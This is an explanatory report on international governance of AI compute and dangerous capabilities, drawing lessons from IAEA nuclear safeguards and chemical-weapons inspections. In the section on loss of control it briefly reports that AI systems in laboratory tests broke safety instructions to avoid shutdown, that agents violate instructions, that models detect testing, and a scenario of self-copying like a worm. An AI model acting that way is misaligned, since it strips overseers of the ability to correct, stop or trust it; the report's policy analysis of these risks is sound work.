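# International governance of AI compute and high-risk AI capabilities: standards for transparency, accountability and redress

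## Compute, dangerous capabilities and the meaning of the three standards

International governance of AI compute and high-risk AI capabilities means rules agreed between states about the computing power behind the most advanced artificial intelligence and the abilities of such AI that could cause mass harm. Most of these rules are still proposals. Governments have adopted principles, resolutions, regional laws and a framework convention on AI, but Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, finds that all of them suffer from limited scope, exclusive membership, a lack of enforcement, or some combination. In a white paper (United Nations, 2024), more than 40 United Nations bodies listed transparency, accountability and redress together as essential to governing AI.

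### How developers train and run advanced AI

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest systems have billions of weights. In training, the developer feeds in text, images or code, measures how far the network's predictions are from the real data, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training, usually much cheaper, then makes the model more useful. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute (computing power) as three technical inputs to AI development. The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

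Developers do the arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips linked by fast networks inside a data centre. The finished weights are a computer file. Running the model to answer a question (inference) takes far less compute than training it, and a few dozen chips may be enough for a single copy. But so many people use these models that inference takes most AI compute overall. Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its AI workload.

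Developers buy so much compute because it has reliably produced better models. Researchers express this as scaling laws. In simplified form, the prediction error L falls as compute C grows:

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction. The compute in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, by the count that Sastry and colleagues use, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Developers closed the gap by spending more on bigger clusters. Few can afford to, and hence only a handful of companies train frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time.

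### Why compute is a point of control

A government that wants to oversee this work needs something it can detect, and large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. The buildings also need permits and grid connections. The world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Satellite images show most large data centres, though a determined state could build underground at extra cost.

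Access to chips can also be denied, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to withhold, since anyone who obtains a copy can make more. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

An inspector can count chips, too, and work out what they are able to do. Suppose a cluster has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and the operator keeps them at 40% of that rate for 90 days:

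20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

The result is an upper limit on the size of any training run the cluster could have completed in that time at that rate. There is no similar calculation for a research team's talent.

Finally, very few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies two further bottlenecks. TSMC also essentially controls the advanced packaging that joins the parts of a chip, and high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of that packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, the processing part of the chip. Someone tracking AI chips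 would therefore learn more from packaging and memory orders than from total wafer output. Epoch AI estimates these figures largely from company revenue and analysts' reports.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. This concentration makes oversight practical because there are few owners to oversee. But an international regime would miss most of this computing power if the United States and China stayed out.

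All of this assumes that frontier progress will continue to depend on very large, concentrated training runs, an assumption Belfield (2024) states openly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Better algorithms, or training spread over many scattered sites, would weaken the case.

### What compute does not reveal

Locating a data centre does not show what its computers are used for. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and AI jobs often share a building with ordinary computing. The owner's name does not identify the developer either, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. To learn who ran which jobs, an inspector needs the data centre's records, which can expose customers' private or commercial information.

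Even a perfect record of a training run leaves the model's abilities uncertain. Scaling laws predict average error, which is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers dispute how much of this comes from all-or-nothing scoring, but either way, it is hard for a regulator to predict whether a model will be able to do a specific harmful task. Belfield concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct. But developers and governments often discover capabilities only after training, or even after release, so compute serves as a proxy that regulators can know beforehand.

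Compute is an imperfect proxy for dangerous capability, and it is especially likely to understate the danger. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous even if its training used a small fraction of the compute used for frontier models. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Someone who obtains a model's weights can also alter its behaviour, including by weakening its safety training, with so little hardware that no one would notice. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, but it cannot prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

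### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause mass harm. Sastry and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that helps someone design a new pathogen. But a blanket ban on biological capabilities would also block beneficial uses. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has covered more than 200 million of them, and over 3 million researchers use the results, some for vaccines and antibiotics. Such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful applications.

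A model with deep knowledge of computer systems could help an attacker write a virus that spreads across the internet. The United Nations panel reports documented cases of criminals already using AI to assist cyberattacks.

Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. The concern centres on agents, AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. According to the panel, there is growing evidence of agents violating instructions, and AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Sastry and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which a model copies itself through networks like a computer worm. Getting from the laboratory findings to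 that scenario requires extrapolation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

All of these harms can spread beyond the country where the model runs. A pathogen design can be emailed, people can carry the pathogen abroad, and malware written in one country works on hospital computers in another. Model weights also cross borders when they are stolen or openly published, and afterwards no regulator can find every copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI are insufficient for the gravest risks and that governments must also oversee its development. They add that a model can do damage while its developer is using it only internally. A country that checks AI products only when they enter its market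 may therefore act too late.

### Transparency, accountability and redress

Transparency is a duty to give specified information to specified recipients in a form they can use and check. The recipient does not have to be the public. A confidential list of chips, given to an inspector who can compare it with the chips in the building, provides more useful transparency than a press release.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard academic definition of accountability. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single superior. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. They may be informal,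 and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, often cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure that parliament then acts on.

Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability also requires both sides to generally accept the standards of conduct and the right of one side to judge the other. On this view, a state that uses force unilaterally constrains its target without holding it accountable. The same reasoning applies to a state that cuts off a rival's chip supply without an agreed rule for doing so.

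Redress is a way for someone who has been wronged to have the wrong examined and put right, by reversal, repair or payment. It differs from accountability in that it focuses on the injured party rather than on the conduct of the party that acted.

**Example: a regulator that publishes everything**

A national AI regulator approves the release of a model. It publishes the developer's declaration, the full test results, its own reasoning and the minutes of its meetings. Months later, criminals use the model to write malware that shuts down hospitals in a neighbouring country. Anyone can read in the minutes that the regulator's staff had seen a warning sign in the tests and approved the model anyway.

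The regulator has been transparent. But no parliament, court or treaty body can summon its director, judge the approval, or attach any consequence to it, so there is no accountability. The hospitals have nowhere to bring a claim, so there is no redress either.

A regime's designer has to provide for accountability and redress separately, because a regime can have either without the other. Giving a parliamentary committee the power to question and dismiss the director would make the regulator accountable, but it would not compensate the hospitals. A no-fault fund could pay them, though the director would still not be accountable to anyone.

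### Who answers to whom

A claim that someone is accountable is incomplete unless it specifies who is accountable, to which forum, for what and with what consequence. Three accountability relationships recur in proposals for governing compute. Below, "the authority" means the international body, existing or proposed, that receives declarations, checks them and reports its findings.

| Relation | Who answers to whom | For what | Possible consequence |
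|---|---|---|---|
| Company to state | Developers, cloud providers and chip makers to a regulator and the courts | True declarations; safe training and release | Fines; a halted training run; loss of access to chips |
| State to other states | A government to the other parties to an agreement | Enforcing the rules at home; declaring its own compute | A public finding of breach; loss of chip imports |
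| Authority to everyone affected | The international body to its member states, and to the people and states its decisions touch | Accurate findings; protection of secrets; fair use of its powers | Removal of its head; budget cuts; reversal of a decision |

A company answers most readily to the state where it is based, but the people it harms may live elsewhere, under a government with no practical power over it. Oweke gives the example of cancer-detection systems, trained on data from high-income countries, that misdiagnose patients across the Global South. Lack of expertise is another obstacle. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess frontier models themselves and so depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. A legal right to question developers does little to help regulators who lack the expertise to judge the answers.

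Accountability between states has to be built by agreement. Grant and Keohane note that nobody delegated power to states, and that where states have no prior obligations, there is no standard to hold them to. Belfield proposes such a standard, under which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The import ban would give the agency's decisions a real consequence, but it would put the most pressure on countries that depend on imports and the least on those that control the supply chain, which also host most frontier development.

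The authority's own position is the most contested, because there are two defensible answers to who may judge it. In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, that right belongs to those who gave the authority its power, while in their participation model it belongs to those affected by its decisions. These answers can diverge widely, as they do at the World Bank, where the major funders control the executive board and senior officials who severely antagonise the United States government are forced out. Under the delegation model this is accountability working properly, but to a poor community living with the effects of a Bank policy it looks like no accountability at all. An AI authority that answered only to the states with the most chips would invite the same complaint.

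Participation is hard to arrange, however. There is no world electorate, and a right to participate for everyone affected would have no limit. Grant and Keohane point out that every buyer of petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. They suggest more modest measures, such as letting outsiders comment on draft rules and opening decisions to press scrutiny. Bovens would not count comments on draft rules as accountability, because consultation comes before a decision and accountability after it. An authority could consult everyone affected about its inspection rules and still leave a state, a company or an injured person with no forum in which to challenge what its inspectors did.

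## What nuclear safeguards require and where they have failed

The closest existing model for an AI authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected civilian nuclear programmes since the 1960s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, deal only with diversion of material to weapons. Separate treaties cover accident notification and liability for damage.

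### From a state's declaration to the yearly conclusion

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and facilities. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA lists the design information it needs for each facility: the layout, the form, quantity, location and flow of nuclear material, and the operator's accounting procedures. The state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility. Inspectors later visit to confirm that the facility matches the plans.

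The operator then accounts for its material. It measures what enters and leaves each area of the plant and periodically counts the stock:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Plants that process nuclear material handle powders and liquids, which are hard to measure exactly, so a measured shortfall does not necessarily mean that material is missing. If a plant processes 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, a loss of 20 kg could pass as measurement error.

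A state can also cheat, for example by overstating its shipments or by borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there. The IAEA assumes that a cheating state will try this, so it puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas to cover the time between visits. During routine inspections, its staff compare the operator's records with the state's reports, check the seals and measure a sample of the material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and had nearly 1,400 cameras in place.

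Environmental sampling can reveal work that the operator never recorded. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to remove completely from a building.

IAEA analysts evaluate each state roughly once a year. They compare what the state reports with what inspectors collect and with other material such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). To go undetected, a false declaration has to be consistent with all three.

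The IAEA's most favourable finding about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. A state can receive it only if it has accepted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites. For 2024 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states. For another 61 that had also accepted the Protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful activities.

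### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA specifies how much missing material they must be able to detect and how quickly.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

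The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting a diversion, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and apply to states for which the IAEA has not drawn a broader conclusion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
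| Unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Iran's stockpile shows how to use the table. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, as reported by Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. If all of it was at 60%:

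440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The numbers also determine how many items an inspector must measure. Suppose a store holds 500 identical containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg. If the inspector measures n containers at random, the chance of missing all four empty ones is about (1 − n/500)^4. The inspector must therefore measure about 220 containers for a 90% chance of catching the theft, but only 27 for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses both levels, calling them "high" and "low".

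These figures partly reflect the IAEA's budget. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. Even with the goal of monthly checks, a well-prepared state could make bomb parts from metal before the next check, because the work takes only 7–10 days.

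### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked whether states' declarations were correct and had much less power to find out whether they were complete. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The IAEA's findings about that fuel were correct, but the inspections gave no warning of Iraq's large secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Part of it was in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

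In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a reform meant to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing powers, including environmental sampling at places its inspectors already visited. Others needed new consent from states, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must provide more information, for instance about making centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to undeclared locations at short notice.

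States are free to refuse an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force by 30 June 2025.

### North Korea and Iran before the Security Council

When inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council.

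North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A freeze negotiated by the United States in 1994 collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006, after which the Council first imposed sanctions.

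Inspectors later returned, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and the IAEA now relies mainly on satellite images, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The images show that North Korea has extended an enrichment plant. The safeguards system had detected the false declaration within about a year, but it had no penalty severe enough to make North Korea comply.

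In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Under a 2015 deal with major powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and implemented the Additional Protocol in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped implementing the protocol in 2021.

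In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites. The agency linked the sites to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran non-compliant, and that day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined.

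Inspectors have still not seen the enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many Iranian facilities that the bombing had not damaged. A new war in February 2026 stopped all inspections, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. Grossi told the Board in June that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026), meaning that it can no longer connect what it last measured with what exists today.

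Iran and the United States signed an interim accord in June 2026. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said it required inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

By November the talks were deadlocked, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The day before, Iran had argued in a statement to member states that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it for further attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports both positions. Iran's argument does not explain the questions about the three older sites, which were raised long before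 the bombing. But any inspection regime faces the problem Iran describes, because a state has less reason to reveal its facilities if doing so may help someone attack them.

Syria's referral ended differently. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Syria had a new government by September 2026, when the IAEA removed the issue from its agenda, as reported in SANA's *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026).

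### The Saudi deal of 2026

Thirty-five years after the discoveries in Iraq, states still negotiate how much access inspectors get. The United States and Saudi Arabia have drafted an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, which American lawmakers had not yet approved in November 2026. It does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed the Additional Protocol.

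A separate US-Saudi text would give the IAEA access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site. The Additional Protocol has the same notice periods, but the Saudi text covers only declared sites, so it would not help inspectors reach a secret plant elsewhere. The IAEA could request a special inspection under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, but North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

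Grossi called the text "a very satisfactory outcome" for this agreement, but added that the protocol provides more access. He is also a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. This does not show that his judgement was wrong, but an AI authority would face the same difficulty if its head needed the support of a state whose agreement it was assessing.

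### What the IAEA publishes and to whom it reports

The IAEA publishes a yearly Safeguards Statement with its conclusions and the number of states that received each one. It keeps states' declarations and detailed inspection results confidential. Reports on individual countries go to member states and are not public by default, so in September 2025 the United States asked for the latest report on Iran to be released (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). Confidentiality is imperfect, since journalists at Reuters and the Associated Press saw the November 2026 report on the day it was circulated.

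The Director General reports quarterly to the Board and annually to the General Conference of all member states, and also briefs the Security Council. A state under investigation can respond in writing. Iran did so in November 2025, when the IAEA circulated Iran's explanatory note as an official document, according to *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025).

By the standards set out earlier, the Board is a real forum for holding states to account, since it can question a government, judge its answers and refer it onwards. Redress is weaker because the standard safeguards agreement allows arbitration of most disputes, but not those over a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted.

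### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec examined 24 IAEA verification tools and looked for an equivalent of each in AI development or compute. She considered how technically difficult each would be, whether it needed cooperation between states, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail and rates their feasibility as high, medium and low:

- **Open-source monitoring (high).** The IAEA's database collects news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build a public version covering model releases, patents and chip shipments without permission from any state or company.
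- **Voluntary reporting (medium).** States can send the IAEA trade data beyond what they owe it, or report more often. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. They could add incident reports and detailed test results, but they could also stop.
- **Physical inventory (low).** Nuclear operators must list all the material at a facility. AI developers or data centre operators could submit confidential lists of their chips, memory and networking hardware. This would need an authority with the power to demand the lists, which does not exist.

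The ratings measure how soon someone could introduce each tool, not how useful it would be. Public sources will probably not reveal a data centre that a state is determined to hide, and voluntary reports come from the companies under scrutiny. The inventory is the tool closest to the core of safeguards, and it is rated low because the institutions it needs do not exist, not because it is technically difficult. Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder because each one is a separate object.

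Other parts of the system transfer less well. Training a model doesn't leave particles for inspectors to collect, as nuclear work does. A compute threshold is only a rough equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA has used the same uranium figures since 1980 because the physics has not changed, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Inspections would also have to be more frequent for AI than for low-enriched uranium, because a 90-day training run could begin and end between two yearly inspections.

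### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed an IAEA for AI as unworkable, citing differences in the technology, enforceability and the role of states. She does not argue for or against the idea herself.

Reactor fuel is an ordinary commercial good, like AI chips, and safeguards allow companies to trade and use it while inspectors check where it goes. But fuel is harder than chips to turn to dangerous uses. The fuel at Bushehr is enriched to 4.5%, and Iran would have to enrich it much further to make a bomb, which takes time and specialised equipment. A chip needs no such conversion, so inspectors would have to check its use as well as its location.

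A more serious problem is that model weights can be copied. When someone steals plutonium, the accounts show a shortage, but copying weights leaves the original file in place. Supporters of compute governance reply that safeguards never controlled nuclear knowledge either, only the material needed to apply it, and that chips could play the same role. Controlling chips works for training, but poorly once the weights exist. An AI regime modelled on safeguards would therefore have to act before or during training, and would need other defences against theft.

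The leading role of private firms in AI is less of an obstacle. Private companies run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA reaches them through their governments, which sign the agreements and compel operators to comply. The agency also works with companies directly. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes a safeguards symposium with an evening devoted to industry and a training day on new reactor designs.

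The IAEA checks all nuclear material only in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, it checks selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and these states can withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an AI authority would have to do its most thorough inspections in two of the countries where nuclear inspectors have the fewest rights.

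## What chemical, biological and export-control regimes require

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, imposes the same duties on all 193 member states. All have given up chemical weapons, and all, including the United States and China, must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The inspectors deal mostly with private companies that make ordinary products, as an AI authority would.

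### Schedules of chemicals and their thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it for a prohibited purpose. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also lists specific chemicals in three schedules, based broadly on how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The Schedule 2 figures below come from *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The other inspection thresholds come from *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority, NACWC.

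| Group | Example | A plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Special rules (see below) | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, part A, other | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
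| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare this production, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

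Under Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a plant must be declared depends on its activity over the previous three years and its plans for the next one, so it cannot avoid declaration by pausing production for a year. If the plant later adds an activity, the state must declare that activity at least five days before it starts. A similar rule for AI would require developers to declare a training run before it begins.

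Lists of controlled chemicals can fall behind new weapons. Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule in 2018, when Russian operatives used one to poison a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Using them as weapons was already illegal under the purpose-based definition, but no plant had to declare them as scheduled chemicals until members added them in 2019. An AI treaty that listed dangerous capabilities would also need a general prohibition to cover those not yet listed.

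### Routine inspections and confidentiality

The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 plant, and the inspection can last no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The OPCW can inspect a site at most twice a year and must choose dates the operator cannot predict. The UK government (2016) tells companies that the inspectors' essential aim is to check that the declaration is accurate.

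The inspection team compares production records with the declaration and follows the chemicals from storage to waste treatment. It looks at reaction vessels from the outside and takes samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. After the first visit, the state and the OPCW normally have 90 days to conclude an agreement on how later inspections of the site will work.

Companies feared that inspectors would leak their formulas and processes, so the convention has a confidentiality annex. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* explains that the annex has the same legal force as the main articles. The OPCW must classify sensitive information, give access only to staff who need it, and investigate suspected leaks. A commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW.

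The annex also states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. If an inspector sells a company's process to a competitor, the organisation can discipline the inspector and a national court may be able to try them, but the company cannot recover its loss from the OPCW. AI developers would probably object to such a clause, because a stolen weights file could be worth far more than one chemical process.

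### Challenge inspections and managed access

Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the procedure for challenge inspections. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. The two sides may then negotiate the exact boundary for up to 72 hours, and access must begin within 108 hours of landing. Meanwhile, the inspectors photograph and log traffic at the exits. They can check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.

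Once inspectors are inside, managed access rules let the host remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. The host may also ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from a doorway. The host may protect secrets on national security grounds, but it may not use those grounds to conceal a breach.

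**Example: managed access at a data centre**

A state suspects that a neighbour's data centre is hosting an undeclared training run. Inspectors find 4,000 servers. The operator says that a bank and a hospital group rent most of them, and it refuses to open any customer's files.

Under rules like the OPCW's, a data-centre operator could refuse an inspection request but would have to offer an alternative. It could let inspectors choose 200 servers at random, trace their cables and read their power and network records with customers' names covered. This could show whether the servers had been working together as one large cluster, without exposing patient records.

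But the time limits would need to change, because digital evidence can disappear much faster than chemical evidence. Traces of a nerve agent can remain in soil or concrete for years, while an operator could delete its logs in minutes and send the model abroad over a network even with inspectors monitoring the site's exits.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma.

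Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection of another state. The accuser has to identify a site and give its reasons, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, and it may request an inspection in return. The power to request inspections may still deter some cheating, although nobody can measure how much. If an AI treaty depended on states accusing one another, inspections, its strongest tool, might never happen, so the authority's own staff should be able to start one.

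### Declared stockpiles and Syria's false declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's last deadline.

That total covers only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and the OPCW has verified their destruction. But the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues raised since 2014, of which Syria had settled seven by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, while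 the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

Chemical attacks continued in Syria after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Fact-Finding Mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint team with the United Nations could name those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted to create their own Investigation and Identification Team, a decision Russia could not veto.

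In 2020 this team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah in March 2017. It was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 it became the first member to lose its vote. The members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

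UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of other compliance shortfalls through responses such as informal clarification and technical help. Those methods suit a government that wants to comply. The sanction on Syria was mild compared with the offence, and it did not make Bashar al-Assad's government disclose its weapons.

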